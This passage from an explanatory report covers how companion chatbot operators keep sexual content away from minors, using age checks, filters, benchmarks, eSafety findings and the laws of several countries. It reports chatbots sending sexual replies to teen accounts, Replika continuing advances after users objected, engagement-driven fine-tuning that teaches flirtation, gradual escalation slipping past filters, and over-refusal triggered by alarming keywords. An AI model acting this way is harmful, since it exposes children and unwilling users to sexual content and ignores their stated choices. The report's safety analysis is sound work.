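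Automated tests could solve some of these problems. *SAFE-Teen* (2026) used a simulated teenager to hold 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. It ran the same scenarios with and without an instruction telling the chatbot that the user was 13 to 17 and to avoid romantic role-play. With so many matched conversations, a study can measure how often a behavior occurs and how a single safeguard changes that rate. This study covered mental health and accessed the models through developer interfaces, so it did not test a companion app's sign-up page or its operator's own filters. The same design could be applied to sexual content if operators allowed it.

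### What one failure proves

A single authentic transcript of a chatbot taking part in sexual role-play with an account registered to a 14-year-old proves that the operator's controls don't always prevent this, however pushy the tester was. Character.AI and Meta both failed in this way in 2025. Small teams found such failures repeatedly within hours or months, so the failures can't have been very rare under the conditions tested.

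A refusal proves much less. If a chatbot refuses n independent prompts in a row, its true failure rate on similar prompts could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. That upper limit is about 3% after 100 refusals and 0.3% after 1,000. ChatGPT's record in the October test is therefore good evidence that in September it was hard to get explicit role-play from the teen version by text, but it can't show that a teenager who kept trying for months would never succeed.

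## Filters and model behaviour inside the conversation

If a minor passes the age check, or if the operator knows a user is 14 and keeps the chat open, protection depends on what the model writes and what the filters block. An operator or its suppliers can change the training data, fine-tuning and system prompt, filter the user's messages and the chatbot's replies, and review the whole conversation.

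### What the model learns

A language model learns to write by predicting the next word across a large collection of text. Removing sexual material from that collection makes the model less likely to produce it. Developers rely mostly on classifiers to find this material, and the classifiers miss some of it. A model trained on a lot of ordinary romance may also still be able to write a sexual scene. If adults pay a companion operator for sexual role-play, the model they use must be able to write it, so only a separate model for minors could be trained without sexual material.

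Character.AI had a separate model for teenagers in 2025. But it told eSafety that all but one of its other proprietary models used the same training data, which it had screened for pornography. The differences between its teen and adult versions therefore probably came mainly from later controls. eSafety did not test the companies' answers.

In fine-tuning, people or a second model score the chatbot's possible replies, and further training makes high-scoring replies more likely. This gives the model a tendency rather than a fixed rule, so a request it refuses nine times may succeed on the tenth. The tendency also depends on what earns a high score. If an operator rewards replies that keep users chatting, and flirtation keeps them chatting, the model will learn to flirt.

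Chai, Character.AI and Nomi all fine-tuned their models on users' conversations. Chai said it removed harmful material before fine-tuning and used a "Family Friendly Score" to penalise unsuitable replies. Character.AI said it also screened the conversations for pornography. Nomi said it checked for child abuse material and self-harm but did not mention other pornography. Chub AI had itself further fine-tuned 56% of its models and reported no tool for finding pornography in the data it used.

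### Instructions, filters and reviews

The system prompt is the set of instructions that the operator sends to the model with every conversation. The operator can use it to tell the model that the user is a teenager and to forbid romance, and can change it in minutes without retraining the model. But in a companion app, the same prompt usually contains a description of the character, which another user may have written. If that description calls for a jealous boyfriend, the model receives conflicting instructions.

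An input filter checks the user's message before it reaches the model, so it can stop an explicit request but can't prevent the model from making a sexual advance unprompted. An output filter checks the model's reply, usually by scoring it and blocking it if the score is above a threshold. Many apps display replies word by word, so the filter must either delay the text or delete something the user has already started to read.

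The operator also has to decide what replaces a blocked reply. *CR4T* (2026), a proposed safeguard for adolescents, rewrites the reply instead of refusing. Its rules for sexual content are to remove explicit descriptions and encourage the user to set clear boundaries or, where appropriate, talk to a trusted adult. A rewrite may annoy a teenager less than a warning, but it works only if the system recognises the reply as sexual.

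A review of the whole conversation can detect that a chat has moved from homework to romance over a month. It takes more computing than checking one message and may come after the first sexual reply, but the operator can still use it to move the account to a stricter mode or alert a moderator.

None of the four companies used sentiment analysis, which classifies text as positive, negative or neutral. Chai told eSafety that this was the wrong tool for fiction and that it analysed the goal of the conversation instead. Chai's objection is reasonable for sexual content, because a flirtatious conversation can be positive throughout.

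### Why single messages are hard to judge

The message "yes, carry on" is harmless after a joke but sexual after a sexual proposal. Role-play is full of such messages because their meaning depends mostly on the scene. Role-play also makes age harder to judge, because when a teenager plays an adult character, a filter that reads only the latest message cannot tell the character's age from the user's.

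Keyword lists miss euphemisms because the listed word never appears. Models can have a similar weakness. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) told six models that the user was a teenager, then sent them 43 requests on subjects such as sex and alcohol and 75 ordinary requests for film and television recommendations. Qwen3.5-27B gave unsuitable replies to none of the requests on sensitive subjects but to 80% of the ordinary ones, often by recommending titles rated for adults. All six models did worse on the ordinary requests.

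The researchers then replaced one phrase in each ordinary request with a word such as "explicit". Qwen's rate of unsuitable replies fell by 57 percentage points, mostly because it refused more often. They also copied the model's internal representation of the changed word from one run into another. This changed the model's behaviour only when they did it in the early layers, which earlier research links more to wording than to reasoning. The model seemed to react more to an alarming word than to the user's age.

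This was not universal, since the same change made Gemini 3 Flash's replies much less suitable. Recommending an adult film is also far milder than taking part in sexual role-play. But a companion that relies on alarming words will do badly with a teenager who avoids them.

Long memory also makes filtering harder, because companion apps can save notes from earlier sessions and send them to the model with the next message. A user can then resume last week's scene by asking to go back to it, and a filter that doesn't receive the notes checks only a harmless request. If a user said earlier that she is 14, that statement may no longer be in the text the model receives unless the operator stored it.

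Gradual escalation can get past a filter with a fixed threshold. If each reply is only slightly more intimate than the last, dozens can pass before one scores high enough to be blocked. By then the model is continuing a long conversation that contains many of its own romantic replies. Common Sense Media found that even the Grok companions built for teenagers drifted this way, becoming less safe in prolonged use and eventually sending explicit content to teen accounts.

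General models' replies to children can also get worse as a conversation continues. Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026), in *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, simulated users aged 7 to 11 and found that reply quality fell by up to 0.96 points on a five-point scale over several turns. That score covers ten kinds of question, so it doesn't show how much of the decline involved sexual content.

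An operator can give the filter the last fifty messages, or a summary of the relationship, instead of a single line. This should catch more escalation, but it costs more to run and can cause new false alarms. A sexual line from yesterday might lead the filter to block an innocent conversation about dinner today.

### Benchmarks with simulated children

The system prompt is the control with the best published measurements. In *SAFE-Teen*, simulated teenagers followed scenarios written by clinicians, and a language model graded the replies they received. A system prompt that gave the user's age range and ruled out romantic role-play cut the failure rate on romantic and sexual boundaries from 26% to 5%.

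A chatbot failed a scenario if it crossed the boundary in any version, so the failure rate per conversation was probably lower than the rate per scenario. But the scenarios were designed around mental health and relationships, and a teenager determined to get sexual role-play might succeed more than 5% of the time. Conversations ended after 20 exchanges, while companion users may continue for months. The automated grader agreed only moderately with clinicians on how well a chatbot had handled a situation.

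The study also found that models can detect a risk without acting on it. Nine chatbots saved the reasoning they produced before replying. Across all kinds of risk, 66% of replies failed when the reasoning missed the risk, and 58% failed when it identified the risk but did not plan every step the rules required. A safeguard therefore needs to specify how the model should respond to a 14-year-old as well as how to recognise one.

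Older results show how much the wording of an instruction matters. *MinorBench* (Khoo, Chua and Shong, 2025) began with more than 26,000 prompts that pupils and teachers had sent to school chatbots. Some pupils had asked for sexual stories and received them. The researchers then wrote 299 test questions, 50 of them sexual, and put them to six models under four system prompts. The table shows the percentage of the sexual questions that each model refused.

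| Model | Teaching assistant for children | Maths tutor for 12-year-olds | Maths tutor told to ignore irrelevant requests | The same, with replies suitable for a 12-year-old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4 | 92 | 100 | 100 |
| o3-mini | 6 | 36 | 96 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 10 | 94 | 100 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 74 | 90 | 100 | 98 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14 | 52 | 98 | 84 |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled) | 6 | 10 | 14 | 24 |

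Operators have newer models now, so these refusal rates are mainly of historical interest. The highest rates came from telling a maths tutor to ignore everything except maths, and a companion can't be restricted that way. Some of the questions were about kissing or relationships, where a careful answer may be better than a refusal. That could explain why o3-mini refused less often after the researchers told it to keep its replies suitable for a 12-year-old.

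Other benchmarks provide less evidence about sexual content than their titles suggest. *Safe-Child-LLM* (Jiao, Murali and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 prompts and judged between 71.5% and 95% of replies safe, depending on the model. It classed only 14 prompts as sexual content, all for ages 13 to 17, and gave no separate result for them, so a model could fail all 14 and still score 93%.

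*SproutBench* (Xing, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 47 models with 1,283 prompts but had no category for sexual content. Models that scored higher on interactivity tended to score lower on age-appropriateness, with a correlation of −0.48. Companion operators want lively, responsive characters, so this trade-off could affect them more than it affects makers of homework tools.

KORA, a newer benchmark, covers 25 risks to children. Herlin reports in *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* that the average model failed in nearly half of the scenarios, and that scores rose by 26 points when researchers told the model the child's age. Newer models were not consistently safer than older ones, so an operator that upgrades its model can weaken a safeguard that worked before. Herlin gives no result for sexual content.

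Almost all of these tests send prompts straight to a model, without a companion's character description, stored memories or filters. The results may therefore overstate the risk in a well-filtered app, or understate it where an operator has fine-tuned the model for romance.

KORA has also tested 11 consumer products through their normal user interfaces, with their filters on, running four conversations per risk on each. Four conversations are enough to find a glaring failure but too few to show reliability, since an app that failed half the time would still pass all four about 6% of the time.

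### Advances that nobody asked for

Benchmarks usually begin with something the child says, but companions can also initiate sexual exchanges. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi (2025), in *AI-induced Sexual Harassment*, used a language model to search 35,105 negative reviews of Replika, posted on Google's app store from September 2017 to October 2023, for complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. The model flagged 1,040 reviews, and human readers confirmed 800 of them.

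In 177 of these reviews, users said the chatbot persisted after they objected. In 79, users complained that it turned sexual very early, sometimes in its first few messages. In 106, they said it had sent or requested unwanted photographs. Reviews could fall into more than one group, and 317 were too vague to classify further.

In the 85 reviews about failed safety measures, users had told the chatbot to stop, voted down its replies or set the relationship to friend or sibling, but it continued. These controls tell the model what the user prefers, but the model may not comply. An output filter could enforce the user's choice by blocking any romantic reply to someone who has selected "sibling".

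Only 21 reviewers said they were minors, and nobody verified their ages. Some users reported that sexual role-play continued after they had told the chatbot they were underage. If those reports are accurate, the chatbot failed to act on information already in the conversation, the same kind of failure Italy's regulator found in Replika in 2023.

The 800 complaints made up 2.3% of the negative reviews. This figure doesn't measure the share of users who received an advance, because most users never write a review and those who welcomed the advances had no reason to complain. The researchers also excluded very long reviews to save money, which may have removed some of the most detailed accounts.

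The product's design may have encouraged some of the advances. In 93 reviews, users described romantic or sexual messages that led to an offer of a paid subscription. If these users were right, a better filter would have conflicted with the company's sales method. The timing of complaints also suggests that product decisions mattered. Complaints rose when Replika's characters became able to send selfies in 2022 and fell after Luka restricted sexual features in early 2023, although press coverage may have affected how many people complained.

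A ban on pornography doesn't necessarily prevent a chatbot from making unprompted sexual advances. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about Character.AI, found that some users were upset by such advances, while others were frustrated that the chatbot offered too little sexual content. An operator that uses one setting for everyone will disappoint one of these groups. If it gives adults a choice, it again needs to know who is an adult.

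### What four companion operators told eSafety

In October 2025, eSafety required Character.AI, Chai, Chub AI and Nomi to describe the controls they had in place from July to September that year. The filter rows in the table cover only the models that eSafety thought should have such checks, so they exclude text-to-speech models, for example. Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave to find its weaknesses.

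| | Character.AI | Chai | Chub AI | Nomi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proprietary models | 33% | 44% | None | 17% |
| Commercial models, original or fine-tuned | 52% | 55% | None | 67% |
| Models fine-tuned by community developers | 15% | None | 100% | 17% |
| Models with an input filter for pornography | All | About two-thirds, counting a partner's checks | None | Half |
| Models with an output filter for pornography | All | About two-thirds | None | Unclear |
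| Trust and safety staff | 37 | 6.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Red-teaming | All models in use | All models in use | Some models | Some models |

eSafety gives conflicting figures for the share of Nomi's models that had no output check for pornography, with 33% in the main text and 67% in the chart description. The self-harm figures conflict in the same way, so one version has probably swapped the checked and unchecked models. Either way, Nomi's main proprietary model lacked the check, according to the main text, and it had no input filter for pornography either.

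These percentages are shares of models, and eSafety doesn't report how much each model was used. One model may write nearly every reply while five others generate images or handle rare tasks. The missing checks on Nomi's main model could therefore affect more conversations than the percentages suggest.

Chub AI relied on choosing models it thought were less likely to produce adult material, but had nothing in place to check whether they did. Both Chub AI and Chai let users switch adult material on and off. A service that sells sexual conversation to adults may deliberately omit a pornography filter. But these services relied on self-declared ages or app-store ratings, so a minor who got in had little or no further protection.

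Character.AI had by far the most extensive controls, but its chatbots still sent sexual replies to testers' child accounts that year. A classifier on every model may still have too lenient a threshold or fail to recognise romance spread over many messages.

Its 37 safety staff included 16 moderators, 11 of them contractors. The service had more than 21 million US accounts, so moderators could read only a tiny fraction of conversations. Nomi had seven employees and said they shared the work. A company that small could buy a filter but would struggle to check how well it worked.

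The companies also differed in how they used red-teaming. Character.AI and Chai said they retrained their classifiers when it exposed a weakness. Nomi said it changed system prompts and held back models that failed its self-harm checks. Chub AI made no changes during the period.

User reports can't fill the gap. Character.AI confirmed 3,164 reports about pornography worldwide in the three months, Chai confirmed 504 and Nomi received none. Nomi's zero is weak evidence that its product produces less sexual content, because people who want that content, including many of the minors the controls are meant to protect, don't report it.

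### The missing precision and recall

None of the four operators gave eSafety a standard error rate for its tools. Character.AI did say that it measured precision and recall, as well as how often its classifiers blocked something, but eSafety's findings include none of the numbers. For an output filter, the two measures are:

Precision = sexual replies flagged ÷ all replies flagged

Recall = sexual replies flagged ÷ all sexual replies

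Suppose a model writes a million replies to minors' accounts in a week, and 2,000 of them are sexual. A filter blocks 1,500 replies, of which 1,200 are sexual. Its precision (the share of blocked replies that are sexual) is 80%, and its recall (the share of sexual replies that it blocks) is 60%, so 800 sexual replies still reach minors. The filter blocks 0.15% of all replies, but that figure doesn't show how accurate it is, because it would be the same if all 1,500 were false alarms.

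A filter's precision is much easier to measure than the share of cases it misses, because someone only has to read what it caught. In the Replika study, the language model selected 1,040 reviews and readers confirmed 800 of them as complaints, a precision of 77%. Nobody read all of the roughly 34,000 other reviews, so the number of complaints the model missed is unknown.

Even a filter designed for young people can miss many risky exchanges. *YouthSafe* (2025) describes a moderation model trained on risky exchanges between young people and AI, including subtle boundary-crossing in romantic chats. The model generally outperformed Aegis, an existing one, but in the category that includes grooming, its precision was 74% and its recall 59%, so it missed about two in five risky cases. That category also includes self-harm and mental health, so recall for sexual content alone could be higher or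 lower.

Operators would need to measure a filter's precision and recall on minors' conversations, because results from adults can mislead. A filter might catch 90% of sexual replies and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If a fifth of the replies to adults are sexual, its precision is about 96%. If only 0.2% of the replies to minors are sexual, its precision falls to about 15%. A company that sees so many false alarms may loosen the filter for teenagers, which lowers recall for the group that most needs protection.

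Measuring recall takes a lot of reading. In the example with a million replies, about one in 1,250 of the unflagged replies is sexual, so reviewers would have to read around 125,000 of them to find 100 misses. A second model could search for likely misses, with people checking its choices and a random sample of the rest. Reviewers would be reading private conversations with children, so the company would need to remove names and limit access.

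The sample would also have to include long conversations and role-play. If a filter catches 95% of sexual replies in the first 20 exchanges but only 60% after the 200th, a test of short chats will measure only the 95% rate.

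## What laws and regulators require of operators

None of the laws and codes discussed here sets a maximum error rate for age checks or content filters. Legislators have used words such as "reasonable", "appropriate" and "highly effective", and left regulators and courts to decide how many failures are too many. Suppose 10,000 minors try to enter an adults-only companion app in a year and its age check passes 2% of them. Whether the operator has broken the law by giving those 200 minors the adult product depends on which standard applies.

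### Reasonable steps

In common-law countries, including the US, the UK and Australia, someone suing for negligence has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take the care a reasonable company would have taken, and harmed them as a result. They can't prove any of these with a 2% failure rate alone.

American courts sometimes judge reasonableness with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. A company is negligent if it omits a precaution for which:

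B < P × L

Under the Hand formula, omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden is less than the probability of harm without it multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a second age check would stop 150 of the 200 minors who get past the first and would cost $150,000 a year. Omitting it would be negligent if the harm avoided were worth more than $1,000 per minor stopped. Courts rarely have such exact figures, but the test explains why the same 2% failure rate could be acceptable for one operator and negligent for another that could have halved it by changing a setting.

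California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires "reasonable measures" against a narrow class of sexual content for known minors. The state's next law, SB 1119, goes much further. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 10 September and that it is named after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after using ChatGPT. The law requires operators that admit children to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from engaging in obscene matter with a child or "expressing or simulating romantic interest in the child" (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). The first clause isn't limited to images, and the second covers role-play too mild to count as obscene.

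SB 1119 gives operators a choice between determining users' ages and giving everyone the protections meant for children. A company that sells romance to adults can't realistically choose the second.

If the operator in the example bars children, most of SB 1119 doesn't apply to it. It must still determine users' ages as the statute prescribes and publish a general description of its method. Families can sue only over breaches of duties that bind operators who admit children, so the 200 minors who got in anyway would probably have no claim under this statute. If the operator instead admits teenagers to an under-18 mode, those 200 are child users it has put in the wrong version, and a court could ask whether its measures were reasonable. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation, which comes to $1 million for all 200, and three times as much for an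 intentional one.

An earlier draft of the bill came closer to a general duty of care. According to the bill's successive summaries on CalMatters (2026), legislators removed a requirement that operators ensure a companion did not pose an unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors, and a provision that would have let families seek punitive damages.

California's move from SB 243 to SB 1119 may also leave a six-month gap. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors and sets no later date for the deletion, so under the state's usual rule it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new duties on sexual and romantic replies don't begin until 1 July. Between those dates, California would apparently have no rule specific to companion AI on sexual content for minors, although negligence and consumer-protection law would still apply.

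Colorado also uses a version of the reasonable-steps standard. Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026) summarises HB 26-1263, which the governor signed on 29 May. From 1 January 2027, operators must estimate users' ages by "commercially reasonable" or "generally accepted" methods. For known minors, they must also take "technically feasible" measures to prevent explicit sexual content and statements that simulate emotional dependence. A face check that passes 2% of minors would probably count as generally accepted, because that rate is close to the best results in NIST's tests. The standard for the filter might be stricter, because a measure can be technically feasible and still cost more than a small company would think reasonable.

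Georgia's SB 540 is a related bill. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), lists Georgia among the states that modelled their chatbot proposals on SB 243. Most of these proposals limit sexually explicit content for minors and leave enforcement to the state attorney general. JCOTS warns that terms such as "reasonable efforts" and "technically feasible" are unclear, and that most states have no technical agency to clarify them.

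### Effective age assurance

Australia's codes have applied to companion chatbots since 9 March 2026. According to eSafety, they require operators to either prevent the service from generating sexually explicit material or use appropriate age assurance.

The maximum penalty of A$49.5 million applies to breaching a direction to comply. The regulator would therefore be more likely to question the operator in the example about its 2% error rate, and perhaps order it to improve, than to fine it immediately. If the operator ignored the order, its original error rate would matter much less.

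Some companies have already changed their products in response to the regulator's attention. Besides the withdrawals by Character.AI and Chub AI, Chai now requires a paid subscription to chat, and Nomi has promised further age assurance. eSafety welcomed these changes, but a subscription is weak evidence of age because a teenager can use a parent's payment account.

The UK's Online Safety Act sets a higher standard for pornography. Services within its scope must use age assurance that is "highly effective" at determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom considers whether a method is technically accurate, robust, reliable and fair, and has not set a numerical pass mark. A check with a 2% error rate in a laboratory could still fail on robustness if teenagers could easily get around it. Fines can reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

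These British duties are limited for companions because the Act's definition of pornographic content excludes text-only material. A companion that sends sexual images needs a highly effective age check, but one that offers only written role-play might not. The government's 2026 plans for sexually explicit chatbot features could close this gap if the resulting rules cover text.

In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms that minors can use to take "appropriate and proportionate" measures to protect them. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines recommend age verification for pornography and treat self-declared age as insufficient. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission uses them to assess compliance. The duty covers only services that spread users' content to the public, so it fits a companion service with a public library of user-made characters better than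 one that offers only private chats.

New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) allows an operator to offer a long list of features only to users whose age it has checked by a permitted method and whom it does not know to be minors. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*. The method must "reasonably guard against circumvention", and a user's own statement counts only if the user claims to be a minor. The operator must offer more than one method, including one that either doesn't need government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the operator.

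Under the New York bill, an operator that uses a permitted age-check method but wrongly passes 2% of minors as adults seems to comply, unless it later learns their ages. An operator with no age check violates the bill each time it provides a banned feature to any New York user, even an adult. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation. If 200 minors each counted as one violation, the maximum would be $5 million, but the bill does not specify whether to count users, conversations or replies. The attorney general can also write more detailed rules, which could include a maximum error rate.

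### Bans on companions for minors

The GUARD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would require age verification for every AI companion account and bar minors from using AI companions. It would also prohibit companies from offering chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct. In the version introduced in October 2025, that prohibition applied to companies that knew of the risk or recklessly disregarded it, so what a company knew about its chatbot's possible behavior would matter more than what it knew about a particular user's age. As of August 2026, JCOTS still listed the bill's status as "introduced," and Congress had not passed any law on chatbots.

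Under such a ban, a companion operator could not lawfully offer even a perfectly filtered under-18 mode, and all 200 minors in the example should have been excluded. The operator's liability for them would depend on whether its verification met the required standard.

In 2025, Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a California bill. According to the California State Assembly, it would have prohibited making a companion available to minors if the companion was "foreseeably capable" of sexually explicit interactions with a child, among other harms. That wording is much stricter than "reasonable measures", because an operator could struggle to prove that its chatbot was incapable of a sexual reply.

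New York's law comes close to a ban on companion chatbots for users known to be minors, because it prohibits many of the features that make a chatbot a companion. The chatbot may not imply that it has a personal relationship with a minor, present itself as a character with human emotions, or use personal matters that the minor mentioned in an earlier session. It also may not produce text that describes sexually explicit conduct. These rules apply to almost any generative AI system that holds a continuing conversation, including general assistants, but not to narrow tools such as customer-service bots.

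### Liability for a defective product

Under US product liability law, a company can be liable for an injury from a defective product even if it took reasonable care. When the alleged defect is in the design, many courts ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. That test still involves some of the cost-benefit weighing used in negligence law.

Only a child who suffered harm could bring such a claim against the operator in the example. The child's lawyers would have to show that a defect in the age check, the filter or the chatbot's design caused the harm. Stopping the other 9,800 minors would not be a complete defence if a safer design was practical, but one failure would not by itself prove a defect. In the US, it is still disputed whether a chatbot counts as a product, and the Character.AI suits settled without a final answer. In the EU, a revised directive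 that applies from 9 December 2026 expressly treats software as a product.

In California, an operator that complies with a chatbot statute can still be liable under other laws, because both SB 243 and SB 1119 preserve operators' duties under those laws. California has not adopted the defence for independently tested systems that the organisers of Australia's trial proposed.

Consumer-protection law depends more on what a company has promised. Eight US states sued OpenAI under such laws in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). A companion operator that advertises "no minors" would find its 200 failures harder to explain than one that accurately calls its check imperfect.

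### What counts as knowing?

Actual knowledge means that the company is aware that a user is a minor. Some laws use a broader test, which also treats a company as knowing what it deliberately ignored or should have discovered. The chatbot laws mostly use actual knowledge, but the newer ones add a duty to find out whether a user is a minor.

| Law | Signed | Rules on sexual content for minors start | When those rules apply |
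|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | 13 October 2025 | 1 January 2026 | The operator "knows" the user is a minor |
| California SB 1119 | 10 September 2026 | 1 July 2027 | The user is under 18 and the operator admits children |
| Colorado HB 26-1263 | 29 May 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The operator "knows" the user is a minor, after a duty to estimate age |
| New York S 9051-B | 28 October 2026 | 1 January 2027 | The operator has "actual knowledge", or has not used a permitted age check |

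SB 243, as passed by the California Legislature, does not require operators to check users' ages. An operator that never asks can say it did not know a user was a minor, while a more careful competitor takes on legal duties by asking.

California closes part of that loophole with *AB 1043*, a separate law on age signals that takes effect on 1 January 2027. A transition period for existing users runs into mid-2027, according to IEEE's *California's Online Age Verification Bill*. An app must request the user's age band from the operating system or app store. The bands are under 13, 13 to 16, 16 to 18, and 18 or over, according to the California State Assembly. A developer that receives a signal is deemed to have actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it ignores the signal. That knowledge extends to every version of the app, so an operator that receives a signal for a 15-year-old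 on the phone app is also deemed to know that user's age range on the website.

SB 1119 requires companion operators to determine age through this system first, even though its signals can be based on self-declared ages. New York would not accept a child's claim to be an adult, but California may let an operator rely on one that arrives through the phone. If the operator can't get an age from the signal, the operator must use the age determination required by California's law on addictive social media feeds.

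### Whether a prediction is knowledge

Under *AB 1043*, a developer may not wilfully disregard "internal clear and convincing information" that a user's age differs from the age signal. In US courts, "clear and convincing" means highly probable, a stricter test than more likely than not. If the phone's signal indicates an adult but the operator's own classifier gives a 60% chance that the user is a minor, that score would probably not meet the test. A 97% score from a well-calibrated classifier probably would, particularly if the user had also mentioned being 14. The law sets no numerical threshold for the cases in between.

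Colorado has a similar rule, which requires developers to use the age signal unless they have "reliable evidence" that the user's age differs, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. An age prediction might meet this standard without meeting a "clear and convincing" one.

SB 243 and the New York and Colorado chatbot laws don't settle whether predicting that a user is a minor counts as knowing it. An operator that moves a user into an under-18 mode because of a prediction would struggle to deny knowing that the user might be a minor, though that is weaker than knowing that the user is one. If the operator predicted that a user was likely a minor and did nothing, a court might see deliberate ignorance. California's consumer privacy law treats a business that wilfully disregards a consumer's age as having actual knowledge of it, according to the California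 Senate, but SB 243 has no such provision.

Even when a user plainly states their age, the law may not treat the operator as knowing it if no employee has read the message. The company's server has received it, and the chatbot may have answered it. If a court required a human reader, operators could avoid knowledge by automating everything. But if receipt were enough, any "I'm 14" typed in a role-play could create legal duties, even when the user was an adult playing a character.

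This uncertainty gives operators a reason to avoid predicting age where the law doesn't require it. An operator that places anyone with at least a 10% chance of being a minor in its under-18 mode will protect more children. But it will also create a list of suspected minors, most of whom may be adults, and lawyers could use that list against it. A rule that protected operators who act on weak evidence, while punishing those who ignore strong evidence, would remove much of this disincentive.

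### Who has to comply

The main duties fall on the company that offers the chatbot to the public. California's SB 1119 defines an operator as a person who makes a companion chatbot available to a user in the state. OpenAI fits that definition if ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot, but probably not when it only supplies a model to another company's app. Colorado covers companies that develop a conversational service and make it publicly available, and companies that offer one to consumers.

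New York defines an operator more broadly, including affiliates, subsidiaries and beneficial owners. Courts can hold related companies jointly liable if those companies structured themselves to avoid responsibility. An operator can't use its terms of service to shift the liability to users.

App stores have narrower duties than chatbot operators. *AB 1043* requires app stores and operating-system companies to send age signals, but it does not make them responsible for a chatbot's replies. Under an April 2026 draft of Colorado's *House Bill 26-1263*, app stores and search engines would not count as operators merely for giving access to a chatbot.

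The API provider therefore has the fewest specific duties, although it could filter sexual replies for many operators at once. A family might still sue it for negligence or for supplying a defective component, as families sued Google in several of the Character.AI cases.

SB 1119 requires independent audits every two years, with the first due by 2029, but it exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue until 2032. The exemption will probably cover most companion companies, including those with the weakest controls in eSafety's inquiry. The audits will be confidential except for summaries.

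### The case for and against mandates

The main argument for legal requirements is that voluntary measures have worked badly. JCOTS cites social media companies, which research and journalism repeatedly found had broken their promises about children's safety. It adds that companies hold the data needed to measure the harm, so waiting for conclusive evidence rewards them for withholding that data. Companion operators fit this pattern, since none of the four that eSafety questioned had a robust age check before the codes applied.

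An operator that checks ages when its competitors don't will lose some adult users to them. A mandate also reduces that loss by requiring every operator to check. This may partly explain why OpenAI supported SB 1119, which Lecher found it did alongside children's groups. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill, according to an analysis for the California Legislature.

Privacy is one of the main objections to age checks, because adults must give up information to prove they are not children. New York tries to limit this by requiring operators to delete age-check data immediately unless they have another legal duty to keep it. But operators want to keep proof of their checks in case they are sued.

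Free speech is a harder issue in the US. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues that services could censor what they show to minors if they know users' ages. A company that fears penalties may block frank advice about contraception along with sexual role-play, because it gains little from allowing the advice. Some laws try to prevent this. SB 1119 protects age-appropriate information about abuse and other unsafe circumstances, and Colorado's act preserves access to certain information under the state constitution.

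In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (June 2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornography sites. The decision makes age checks for explicit sexual content easier to defend, but it did not concern romance, flattery or a chatbot's memory. New York's ban on sexual material is therefore probably easier to defend in court than its ban on outputs framed as the chatbot's opinions. JCOTS notes that courts may also have to decide whether chatbot output is protected speech and whether users have a right to receive it.

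Critics also object that broad rules exclude teenagers from useful tools. The Business Council of New York State said the New York bill would "effectively ban minors" from increasingly essential technology, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill*. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that several of the bill's categories were broad or undefined, making it hard to tell ordinary responsiveness from prohibited behaviour. A homework assistant that remembers a student's anxiety about an exam could break the rule on memory, even if the student found this helpful.

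Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) defends the law's breadth by arguing that features such as personification and emotional engagement simulate companionship. This is a weaker reason for a broad law if the only aim is to prevent sexual interactions. A ban on sexual role-play alone leaves a 15-year-old with access to homework help and advice, while a ban on all companions also takes away conversations that some teenagers value because they can talk without being judged.

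JCOTS suggests a less intrusive rule, under which chatbots would exclude sexual and romantic conversation by default for all users, who would need an account to unlock it. This would protect many children who never look for such content, without requiring age checks for adults who don't want it. A teenager could still open an account to unlock the content, so the operator would need to check users' ages before unlocking it.

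## Combining the controls of platform, API provider and operator

The platform, the API provider and the operator each have information or powers that the others lack, so cooperating is the best way for them to keep sexual conversation off until an adult unlocks it.

| Party | What it can know | What it can do alone | What it usually can't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | The birthdate on the user's account, and sometimes how the user proved it | Block a download or send the app an age band | What the chatbot writes, or who opens the companion's website in a browser |
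| API provider | The text going into and out of its own model, for every operator it supplies | Filter text or suspend an operator | The user's age, or what the app's other models write |
| Operator | The result of its age check, the character's description, stored memories and the whole conversation | Choose models, set limits, repeat age checks and close accounts | Whether a platform's adult signal rests on a false birthdate |

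The operator has the most information and the most options. eSafety holds that an operator using someone else's model can still check inputs and outputs, and is responsible for doing so. Anthropic's *Child safety guidance for developers* divides the work similarly. Anthropic trains its models to refuse requests that sexualise minors and monitors how developers use them, but it leaves the developer, who controls the design and the user base, to manage the risks of each product. This division serves Anthropic's interests, but it also reflects a limit on what an API provider can do, since it can't tell a 15-year-old playing an adult character from an adult.

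### What the platforms now send

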